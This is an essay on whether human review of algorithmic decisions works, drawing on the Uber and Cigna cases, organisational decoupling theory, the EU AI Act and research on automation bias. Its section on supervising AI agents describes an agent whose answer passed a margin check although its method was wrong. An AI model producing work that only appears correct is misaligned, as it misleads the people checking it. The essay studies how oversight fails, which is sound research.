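The EDPS also suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume by default that the system is deciding. Its example is a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to predict which suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The presumption is a sensible precaution, since little harm is done if a process treated as automated turns out not to be. It is much weaker as a finding about what the officers did, because they may have followed the tool without thinking, or have thought about it and agreed. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so the paper shouldn't be cited as settling when a decision counts as automated.

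### Two signatures at Uber

The best-known court ruling on this point concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. They argued in the Amsterdam district court that an algorithm had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that software only flagged possible fraud, and that its risk team then investigated and two employees had to agree before anyone lost an account. In March 2021 the court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

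The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber hadn't shown that its employees had any real influence on the outcome, and it had told the judges nothing about their qualifications or level of knowledge. The court found that the human involvement was little more than a purely symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers the information that the appeal judges had required.

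The two courts disagreed about what Uber had to prove. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, which looked good on paper because it required two reviewers instead of one. The appeal judges wanted evidence of what those reviewers did and could do. An organisation accused of nominal review therefore can't defend itself simply by producing its manual. But Uber's failure to show that its reviewers had influence doesn't prove that they had none, so the ruling leaves open what happened in its risk team. That failure was legally enough because the company had the records, but a sociologist would need to know more about what the reviewers did before calling it decoupling.

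In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a much larger case about deactivations of other drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority found no human assessment when software blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

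If the authority is right, there was no review to classify, and Uber resembles the agency that released the day's proposals in one batch. If Uber is right that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, the next question is whether those people could and did change anything, which is the point Uber lost on in 2023.

### A second per claim at Cigna

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described a more extreme process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), written for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Insurance laws in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PXDX that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, the system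 sent the claim to a doctor, who could sign off on rejections in batches without opening the patient's file.

According to company records the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that it took ten seconds to do fifty.

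Cigna disputes the account. It has said that the system checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because it runs after treatment. Patients sued the company in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. That ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

Cigna's defence matters because it concerns the rule rather than the doctors. If rejecting a claim over a mismatched code requires no medical judgement, perhaps no doctor needed to look and the 1.2 seconds are harmless, but if it does, nobody exercised that judgement. The defence can't support a claim that the doctors reviewed the cases, because a doctor can't read a patient's file in a second and the process did not require her to open it.

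Cigna is a much clearer example than Uber of an organisation not following its own rule. Its reviewers spent too little time on each case to have done what the rule describes, so we don't need to guess what they were thinking. Most cases will be harder to judge, because a reviewer who spends four minutes on each file may or may not be thinking carefully about it.

### Evading a rule and muddling through

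A rule can go unapplied because the people in charge prefer it that way, or because those lower down can't agree on what it means or don't know how to apply it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) separated these two cases. The researchers studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries that had adopted corporate social responsibility policies. They grouped the companies in pairs and threes of similar size and reach, so that each company that carried out its policy could be compared with at least one that did so less consistently. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and trade unionists.

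Seven of the companies carried out their policies consistently, five did so in part, and five largely did not. Using a method related to the one Bromley and colleagues applied to charities, Crilly and colleagues found two combinations of conditions that were associated with a gap between policy and practice.

They call one of them evasive decoupling. It occurred in companies that could hide what they were doing, where executives saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and managers disagreed about it. Three companies fit this description, and in all three the unit responsible for the policy belonged to communications or corporate relations. Outsiders accused these companies of playing a game.

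In the other combination, which Crilly and colleagues call emergent decoupling, managers disagreed with one another and outsiders also wanted conflicting things. It occurred even where companies couldn't easily hide the gap between policy and practice. Three companies fitted this pattern too, and they found little sign that head office meant to deceive anyone. Business units and regions had considerable freedom in how they applied the policy, and good practice in one place didn't spread to others. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even headquarters staff didn't have enough information about conditions there.

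"Emergent" decoupling can include deliberate choices. A regional head at one of these companies withdrew from an education project on purpose and justified it by local conditions. The gap was unintended only from the point of view of the company's leaders. The two combinations also leave a good deal of the decoupling unexplained. The study gives them a coverage score of 0.58, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all of it. One mining or oil company fits neither combination, because its managers agreed that their responsibilities were narrow and it spent little on the policy.

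The recruiters in the ICO's report look more like the companies that muddled through in Crilly and colleagues' study, which wasn't about human review. The recruiters had told their managers to review the scores, and most believed this was happening. The managers had a large number of applications and a tool that sorted them by promise, so they concentrated on the top of the list, and red candidates could go unread without anyone deciding that they should.

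Cigna's case looks more like evasion, though this is an inference. A company that lets doctors reject fifty claims with one action can't expect them to read fifty files. ProPublica also described an internal estimate of what the company would save by adding a particular nerve test to the list. Patients could not see how long a doctor had spent on their claim, which fits the finding that evasion goes with concealment. The Uber judgment provides less evidence, because the judges did not need to decide what the company intended.

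The difference affects which remedies would help. Where leaders are evading a rule, training reviewers more will do little, because the process already works as the leaders intended. Publishing the records or imposing penalties is more likely to work. Penalties aimed at the recruiters, however, might only lead them to write better manuals, when their managers need shorter lists or a reason to open the red files. Putting a rule into practice may also take time. One bank in the study had only recently adopted its policy and had a mediocre record when the researchers interviewed its executives, but later ratings suggested that it was improving. If nobody follows a review rule in its first year, that doesn't necessarily mean they are evading it.

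### What the rule asks the person to do

Everything so far depends on rules that require real involvement. Some rules require less, and then the click complies.

The clearest example is in the Act that put "meaningful" into British law. Most organisations, including the police, now have to meet that test. For the intelligence services, though, a decision is entirely automated only if the process doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who accepts every proposal unread has had that opportunity, so the service has satisfied this provision. If an officer in a benefits office did the same, the decisions would count as entirely automated.

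Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

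Article 14 mainly requires providers to design systems so that review is possible. A provider can meet most of it even if nobody ever presses the override button. A reviewer's habits are mostly outside the provider's control. Oversight that never changes anything is arguably not "effective", though, and the article does state that oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

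No court has had to settle this, because the duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Does confirming everything unread satisfy it? |
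|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 | Actual influence, by someone with authority and competence who considers the data | No |
| UK general test | Meaningful human involvement | No, on the ICO's draft reading |
| UK test for the intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | A system that people are able to oversee and override | Probably, as far as the provider is concerned |
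| AI Act, Article 14, remote identification | Separate verification by two competent people | No |
| An agency manual that requires a recorded confirmation | A click | Yes |

The last row is invented, but it probably matters most often, because staff follow manuals and rarely read statutes. Suppose the benefits agency's lawyers know that a person must be meaningfully involved, and its managers turn this into an instruction in the manual that caseworkers must confirm each proposal on screen. The caseworkers do so every time. Their practice matches the manual but falls short of the law. Whether the agency shows policy-practice decoupling depends on whether the law or the manual counts as its policy, and an investigator who compares the log with the manual will find no problem.

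Those who hold this view can answer that the law is the policy, and that a manual which weakens it is one way an organisation fails to carry it out. That is a good answer where the law is as demanding as the guidelines on Article 22. It doesn't work for the intelligence services, where the law itself is weakly worded. Nor does it work for an organisation that adopts review voluntarily and makes only the weak promise that "a member of staff sees every case", because the organisation keeps that promise as long as staff see every case.

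The view is more useful as a claim about particular rules than as a definition of review. Defining review so that a person without influence never counts as reviewing, whatever the rule says, would avoid this difficulty, but it would make the view true by definition, and no evidence about reviewers could count against it. If a rule requires a person to weigh the case and be able to change the result, confirming the result without reading the case breaks the rule, and so does a careful reading by someone with no authority to reject the result. But an organisation has carried out its rule, though a weak one, if the rule requires only a person's presence or signature and the organisation provides it.

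A reviewer can satisfy even the demanding wording and still approve wrongful decisions. The ICO asks for a trained person with discretion who considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect. A caseworker could meet all of those conditions. She could open each file, read the claimant's letters, know that the system makes mistakes, and have rejected its proposals before without getting into trouble. She might still find the system's reasoning persuasive and confirm the wrongful stoppages along with the rest. Nobody could fairly accuse her or her agency of ignoring the rule.

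## The view that review is carried out and fails its purpose

Some critics think that human reviewers mostly do what the rule requires, and that the rule fails because the people who wrote it were wrong about what a reviewer can do. A hospital would have the same problem if it required its nurses to estimate every patient's blood pressure by looking at the patient. The nurses might do this faithfully, and the hospital could prove it from the charts, but the estimates would be poor because nobody can see blood pressure.

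These critics would regard a caseworker who reads every file and still confirms the wrongful stoppages as an ordinary case. In their view, disciplining her would achieve little, and a more conscientious replacement would probably make similar mistakes. If they are right, human review is an example of means-ends decoupling. Most of them don't use that term, so applying it to their view is again an interpretation.

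### Forty-one policies and a shared assumption

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the fullest case for this view. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a defendant's risk score. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 are laws or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and the other ten concern risk-assessment tools used in US criminal justice and in child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

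Twenty of the documents, including the GDPR, restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Northpointe, for example, which developed the COMPAS risk score used in American courts, advises staff to override the score where their professional judgement suggests it. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information herself.

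Green complains that an organisation can escape the twenty restrictions by adding a token person, which is much the same complaint the European regulators make. It concerns review that never really happens, whereas his argument that people can review properly and still fail rests on the other 21 documents.

He argues that people use discretion badly. Studies have found that they discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool would have released. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that review is working.

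He argues that requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve the problem either. Judges can already disagree with the score. The studies he cites found that explanations of how an algorithm reached its result don't help people use it better and can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Asking people to weigh all the information may not help either, since researchers have found that they keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

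Green says that the vast majority of the research points this way, but he reports one exception, a study of the Allegheny County tool which found that staff overrode many of its errors. This is only one study, but it concerns public employees handling real cases, whereas some of the evidence that review fails comes from lay people and law students making simulated decisions. It shows that reviewers can sometimes do the job, but it doesn't refute Green's claim that they can't do it reliably.

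Green also argues that ineffective review does harm because it reassures people. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change one, the judge's discretion hasn't removed the court's worries about the score's accuracy.

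Blame can also shift to the person nearest the decision. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

This part of Green's argument helps with the dispute about the label because it describes outside approval that helps keep a failing policy in place, which the narrower definition suggested earlier requires. In his account, review reassures courts and the public, so an agency has a reason to keep its reviewers whether or not they catch errors. His examples show how this can happen, but not how often it does.

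### Justifying the algorithm before adopting it

Green would let agencies rely on human review only after they show that it works, as part of a procedure he calls institutional oversight.

Under this procedure, an agency would first write a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. He would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Where it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little human involvement, and too much involvement could make the decisions worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps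 them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that still wanted to combine human review with automated decisions would have to test the combination. He suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

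Green's proposal mainly shifts the burden of proof. At present the benefits agency can point to its reviewers, and a critic has to show that they miss wrongful stoppages. Green would presume that they miss them until the agency showed otherwise. A laboratory trial isn't conclusive, because people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they will after two years in the job. This is presumably one reason he also asks for monitoring.

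### Why a careful reviewer can still fail

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, divide the ways such arrangements fail into five groups: failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface and the person, and failures caused by outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Failures of the person include automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage. Greater effort doesn't always prevent these, and it has little effect on the other four groups.

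Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The caseworker who confirms a stoppage with a contradictory letter in front of her is following wrong advice.

She may have read the letter attentively, but she read it after seeing the proposal. Green reports that in simulated decisions about bail and sentencing, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations without realising it. Someone who is unaware of this shift can't correct it by concentrating harder. Green also raises a difficulty that Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations usually adopt automated systems because they do the job better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the results. He argues that judging whether a prediction is right is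 harder than making one.

That argument is stronger for predictions than for facts. A judge has no special knowledge of whether a defendant will reoffend, but a caseworker can telephone the claimant and learn that the second income in the records belongs to a relative with the same name, which the system could not have detected. Looking for new information in this way can overcome automation bias, whereas studying the information already on the screen more carefully often can't.

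*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's documents about a system for processing visitor visa applications with what applicants write online. The immigration department uses the system to sort applications by complexity. The system can also decide that an applicant is eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on every application, but according to the department's own impact assessment, they don't know the rules that sorted the applications and don't receive the system's analysis.

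There is a good reason for this, since an officer can't defer to an analysis she never sees. Das and colleagues describe the arrangement as insulating officers' discretion from the algorithm. But it also keeps the officer from checking the sorting. If the system puts a simple application among the complex ones, she sees only another application in her queue. She may decide it correctly without knowing that the applicant waited months longer than necessary.

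The wait can matter as much as the decision. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5 percent of which dealt specifically with visitor visas. One writer hoped that her parents could be with her when her baby was born. Others compared their waits with the official processing time, which one of them said had risen from around 210 days to over 390. The department had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The posts describe a part of the process, the wait, that careful officers have no means of correcting. They don't show that the sorting caused any particular delay, and neither the posts nor the documents show how officers decide.

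Software can also select the facts an officer sees within a case. Since 2018 the same department has used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses application files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers and advocates have complained that officers sometimes relied on these instead of the full applications. The department replies that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions. More diligence might help here, because an officer could open the full file, but she would first have to suspect that the summary had left something out.

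Human review can be done well and still come too late to prevent harm. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people the right to ask for human review after a computer has made a decision about them. Green objects that many people don't know about this right or can't use it, and that redress can be slow. Suppose the benefits agency stops a payment, the claimant appeals, and three weeks later a reviewer restores it with arrears. Even if the reviewer did excellent work, the claimant has already missed the rent. The agency could avoid this by continuing to pay until the review is over, but that decision is the agency's, not the reviewer's.

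Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a good AI agent can be harder to supervise than a bad one. AI agents are programs that take a goal from a user, make a plan and carry it out with other software. When an agent is nearly always right, its users become complacent and are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

Effort helps less than one might expect when few proposals are wrong. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 proposed stoppages are wrong. A caseworker who checks 40 a day will meet about one wrongful stoppage a week. Suppose also that she is good at her job, spotting four out of five wrongful proposals and doubting only one in twenty correct ones. In 1,000 files she will doubt about 54 proposals. If she rejects them all, she saves four people from a wrongful stoppage and blocks about 50 correct ones.

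If she resolved to be more suspicious, she might catch all five but also doubt one correct proposal in ten, about 100 in all. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to stop a payment wrongly than to continue one wrongly. Either way, she would learn from experience that her doubts are usually mistaken, and it would be reasonable for her to trust them less. She can avoid this only if she has a way to settle doubts, such as a telephone call, and enough time to use it.

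People who see a system fail can learn where to expect the next failure, as Passi and Singh observe of agents. But a caseworker who confirms a wrongful stoppage learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and somebody tells her the result. If she rejects a correct proposal, however, an auditor looking for overpayments may well tell her. This feedback pushes her towards confirming, and she may sincerely believe that she has a good record. Reading files more carefully won't show her how her earlier decisions turned out. This argument rests more on reasoning than on studies of reviewers, but an agency could test it cheaply by sending reviewers the results of appeals.

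The form of the question also limits the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues describe arrangements for human review using an idea from the theory of computation, a machine that can pause to consult an outside source called an oracle, which here is the person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of stopping the process. They call a process with no real questions trivial monitoring, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the process has one real question and ends with the person's answer, as when the driver chooses among several routes. In involved interaction, there is more than one real question, as when the driver and the planner work out the journey together.

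By this definition, a caseworker who can only confirm or reject a stoppage is a trivial monitor, however carefully she reads. The name is a little unfair, since the claimant needs a wrongful stoppage to be rejected, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person who can only halt a process may still be crucial to its safety. But if the caseworker can't also correct the record that caused the error, the system may propose the same stoppage again next month.

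### Supervising agents

AI agents make several of these problems worse because they take many steps between the request and the result. Passi and Singh, writing for the research organisation Data & Society, say that a person can supervise an agent only if she knows enough about what it can do, can see enough of what it is doing, can control its behaviour, and can intervene in time. In their experience, the companies that build agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, but neglect to help users understand and observe the agent. A user who approves each request may be doing everything the company asks without being able to tell what she has approved.

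In one test, researchers asked five cooperating agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering. A person would need about half an hour to read the 7,230-word log at an ordinary pace, and might still not learn why the agents trusted one source over another.

Passi and Singh also spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the figures for each fly and then averaging across the group. An agent's answer passed because it fell within the permitted margin. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly's figures for the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. A reviewer who conscientiously checked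 every answer but not the method would have approved the work.

They conclude that a human-in-the-loop arrangement "can exist formally while failing substantively". But the laboratory also provides evidence that review can work, since these scientists did find the mistake. They knew how the work should be done, had a record of what the agent did, and were responsible for checking it. Most people who use an agent at work have less of all three, which suggests that the failure may have more to do with their circumstances than with the limits of human attention.

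### AI ethics as a candidate

One study does apply the sociologists' term to work close to human review. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to the ethical principles that technology companies publish. Following Bromley and Powell, they call AI ethics "a good candidate for means-ends decoupling" because the companies face outside scrutiny and the results are hard to measure.

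Most of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but the interviewees could rarely require them to change anything, and the teams were under pressure to meet launch dates. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only when they had trained a model and were about to release it. The ethics staff might then give good advice too late to change much, like the reviewer who restores a payment after the rent is due. Several interviewees recalled a problem that the company should have solved by not using AI for that feature.

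The companies also judged work by numbers. One former intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restraining it, and he didn't see anyone find such proof while he was there. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships the ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

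Much of this is evidence of policy-practice decoupling. A product manager who ignores the ethics team's advice isn't applying the company's principles, so the case can't show whether applying them would do any good. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Ali and colleagues conclude that policies, practices and outcomes are all decoupled. They didn't compare the harm done by products whose teams followed the advice with the harm done by other products, so their study is only a candidate example of means-ends decoupling.

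Even if means-ends decoupling describes AI ethics work, it doesn't automatically describe case review. An ethics worker advises on a whole product and usually can't overrule anyone, while a caseworker has formal power over each decision. AI ethics is a good candidate for the label because its results are hard to measure. That is less true in a benefits office, because it is easier to say what counts as a wrongful stoppage of benefits than what counts as a fair product.

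### Whether more resources would make the same policy work

Many people who study oversight would accept most of this but conclude that the policy may be sound and that reviewers may need better equipment and more time. Similarly, the nurses could measure blood pressure well if the hospital bought them cuffs.

Several recent papers lean toward this view. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, law, psychology and other fields, argues that effective oversight has to be designed, with attention to the people, the technology and the organisation together. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection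 they need. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects such decisions. Passi and Singh want employers who require oversight to provide time, training and staff for it.

If defenders of human review are right that it would work when properly carried out, its failure is a case of policy-practice decoupling rather than means-ends decoupling. Bromley and colleagues count a policy as symbolically adopted when an organisation lacks the capacity to implement it meaningfully. An agency that demands careful review but gives each reviewer 300 files a day would fit this description, because it never provided for the review it promised.

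How far this view succeeds depends on why review fails, because some remedies cost money and others change what the rule requires people to do.

| Why careful review fails | What might help | Is it the same policy with more resources? |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the proposal | Reviewers decide before they see the proposal | No, the procedure is different |
| Sorting that reviewers don't see | Someone examines a sample of the sorting | No, this is an additional task |
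| Review after the harm | Payments continue until the review ends | No, the agency has to change its rule |
| Errors that are too rare | Fewer files each, and time to settle doubts | Largely |
| No news of past decisions | Reviewers receive the results of appeals | Largely |

Green agrees that some improvement is likely, citing experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But he notes that training reduces automation bias without removing it. He also thinks that even perfect review could do harm by making an unjust system harder to oppose, though this is an objection to the system and doesn't show that the review fails.

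The cost of adequate review is a more serious problem for the reply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a familiar trade-off in supervising automated systems, between automation bias and doing everything oneself. Suppose the benefits agency's system makes 1,000 proposals a week. Checking each for five minutes takes about 83 hours, or a little over two full-time staff. If a proper examination takes 45 minutes, the agency needs 750 hours, or twenty staff, and it may have bought the system to avoid employing them. If the agency could afford only five minutes a file and knew that was too little, it adopted a policy it did not intend to pay for. If it believed five minutes was enough, it made the mistake Green describes.

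An agency could test which is true of its own reviewers by giving some of them more time and better information and checking whether they let fewer wrongful stoppages through. It would first have to decide what counts as an improvement, and Green doubts that most oversight policies allow this. Governments want algorithms for their consistency and reviewers for their flexibility, but the policies don't specify how to choose when the two conflict. A judge who departs from a risk score may be undermining the consistency the court wanted from the tool or using her discretion as the court intended.

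## Which purpose the review is judged by

Most criticism of human review concerns whether reviewers catch mistakes. Catching mistakes is an obvious purpose for a benefits agency, where a missed one can leave someone unable to pay the rent. But legislators may also want claimants to be able to put their case to a person, get reasons for a decision, challenge it, or know who is responsible for it. Because a review can be useless for one of these purposes and good for another, anyone who diagnoses means-ends decoupling has to name the purpose first.

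### Nine jobs for a reviewer

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what they want her to do. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether adding her has worked. The paper lists nine roles she could have, and describes the list as illustrative rather than complete.

The most familiar role of human review is to correct mistakes, and not only factual ones. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust the estimate. A reviewer may also correct a result that fits the data but reflects a bias that society rejects.

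The reviewer may instead be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for the result. She may also be there to slow the process down, preserve a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people use the system. Or she may be a "stand-in", whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

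Crootof and colleagues don't list challenge as a separate role. They treat it as something that reasons make possible and that helps protect dignity. Separating it is still useful, because a claimant can receive a clear explanation and have no way to dispute it.

These roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached the result but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. The table applies this reasoning to the benefits agency. Its entries on dignity and challenge go beyond what Crootof and colleagues say.

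| Purpose | What the reviewer needs | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Power to change the result | She confirms wrongful stoppages or rejects correct ones |
| Giving reasons | Insight into how the system reached its result | She can say only that the computer flagged the payment |
| Protecting dignity | Time to listen and, on most accounts, some influence | She treats the claimant as a file to clear |
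| Allowing challenge | The claimant's evidence and power to reverse the decision | Nobody who can act on the claimant's letter reads it |
| Placing responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time | The agency blames her for a result she couldn't change |

Even when the purpose of a review is named, people can still disagree about the standard it should meet. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of the accusations it made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person reviewed. The reviewers seem to have done much better than the computer alone, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of case. But a 44 percent error rate still fails any ordinary standard of accuracy. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding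 of fraud, which does not settle how many wrong findings would be acceptable.

### A useless check that is a decent hearing

Suppose the benefits agency lets claimants speak to a caseworker before it stops their payments, and 200 of them do. The system is wrong about 20 of them. The caseworker spends half an hour with each claimant, explains why the system proposed the stoppage, listens, and then decides. She has the authority to reject any proposal, and she rejects 20. But she is poor at telling true accounts from false ones, and she tends to believe people who speak well. Only two of her rejections prevent a wrongful stoppage. The other 18 let people keep receiving payments they have no right to.

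Without the hearings, the agency would have made 20 mistakes. With them it made 36, because 18 people still lost their payments wrongly and 18 others kept theirs wrongly. The caseworker rejected one in ten of the wrongful proposals and one in ten of the correct ones, so she did no better than if she had rejected a tenth of all proposals at random. This is means-ends decoupling, because she followed the rule faithfully but the rule failed as a means of correcting errors.

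But all 200 claimants learned why the agency wanted to stop their payments and put their case to the person who decided. If the legislature introduced the hearings so that nobody would lose a payment without being heard, the rule did what the legislature wanted. An auditor and a claimants' advocate could agree on every fact about these hearings and reach opposite conclusions.

Some lawyers think a hearing has this kind of value apart from its accuracy. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work, argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing their benefits would mean. It also criticizes the US Supreme Court's usual test for how much procedure a claimant should get for often leaving out the effect on dignity.

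The same essay cites an older Supreme Court case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. By that standard, a caseworker who takes notes for a computer that then decides hasn't given the claimant a hearing. Presumably, a caseworker who would have confirmed any proposal whatever the claimant told her hasn't given one either. So an agency can't make nominal review acceptable by calling it a hearing. But a caseworker who listened with an open mind to 200 people and rejected none of the proposals would have given them hearings, so the number of proposals a caseworker rejects can't show whether she gave hearings.

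How much credit she deserves depends on what dignity requires. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument. In the strong version, a decision is more humane just because a human takes part in it. An official who rubber-stamps decisions would then be enough, and review could hardly ever fail. In the weak version, which they find more palatable, the person protects dignity by doing something for the claimant, such as considering her circumstances or letting her contest the decision.

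The weak version is more plausible, but it makes dignity harder to separate from accuracy. What the claimants said influenced the caseworker, but whether it was true made no difference. One of the 18 who wrongly lost their payments could reasonably say that the agency had listened politely and then ignored the only thing that mattered. The hearings succeed if claimants needed only a voice and a decision-maker who listened, but probably not if they also needed someone able to judge what they said.

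Asking the claimants whether they felt respected wouldn't resolve this. Crootof and colleagues cite Martin and Waldman's finding that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them. A person who explains the decision might therefore make it more acceptable even if the explanation is wrong. Claimants could report feeling as respected by a friendly clerk with no power over the decision as by the caseworker who makes it.

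An agency with a bad audit also has a reason to say that its hearings were always about dignity. Such a claim is hard to judge because, as Haack and Schoeneborn point out, people may discover their goals after the fact. The best protection is to look for the purpose in documents written before the results came in. These may name more than one purpose. Crootof and colleagues, for example, found a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals in the draft of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In such a case the diagnosis has two parts, since the hearings can fail at one purpose and succeed at the other.

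### Definitions that include the result

The EDPS's 2025 paper defines both meaningful and effective oversight as improving results. Meaningful oversight is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions" that a system takes, as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The two differ slightly, because a reviewer who restores a payment three weeks after the rent was due has improved the decision but has done less for the outcome.

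The caseworker with her 200 hearings meets neither. She made the decisions worse overall, so her involvement was not meaningful, even though she had authority, read the files and listened. The EDPS looks for a positive effect on outcomes and treats reducing risk as the main objective of oversight, so it would not be enough to argue that a fair hearing promotes fairness.

Under these definitions, if the agency's rule requires meaningful oversight in the EDPS's sense, every case of means-ends decoupling is also a case of policy-practice decoupling. Careful review that improves nothing fails its purpose, which is means-ends decoupling. But it also doesn't count as meaningful oversight, so the agency hasn't carried out its rule, which is policy-practice decoupling. The agency might then discipline or retrain staff who had done everything anyone could have told them to do.

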